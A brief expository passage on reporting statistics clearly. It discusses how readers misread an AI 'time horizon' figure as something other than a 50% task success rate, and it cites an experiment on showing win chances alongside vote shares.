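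Readers may remember only one number, even if a report gives several. The misreadings that Kwa lists show how easily readers forget that a time horizon refers to a 50% success rate. But people can sometimes use two numbers. In Westwood and colleagues' experiment, fewer people mistook the chance of winning for a vote share when they saw both figures. The French voters who saw both were also the best at naming the finalists.

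If there is room for only one number, the writer should choose the one that suits the reader's decision. A chance of winning is more useful for betting on who will win, and an expected loss for deciding how much money to set aside. The writer can still include the success rate in the same phrase. "Completes half of tasks that take people 12 hours" is only a little longer than "can do 12 hours of work".
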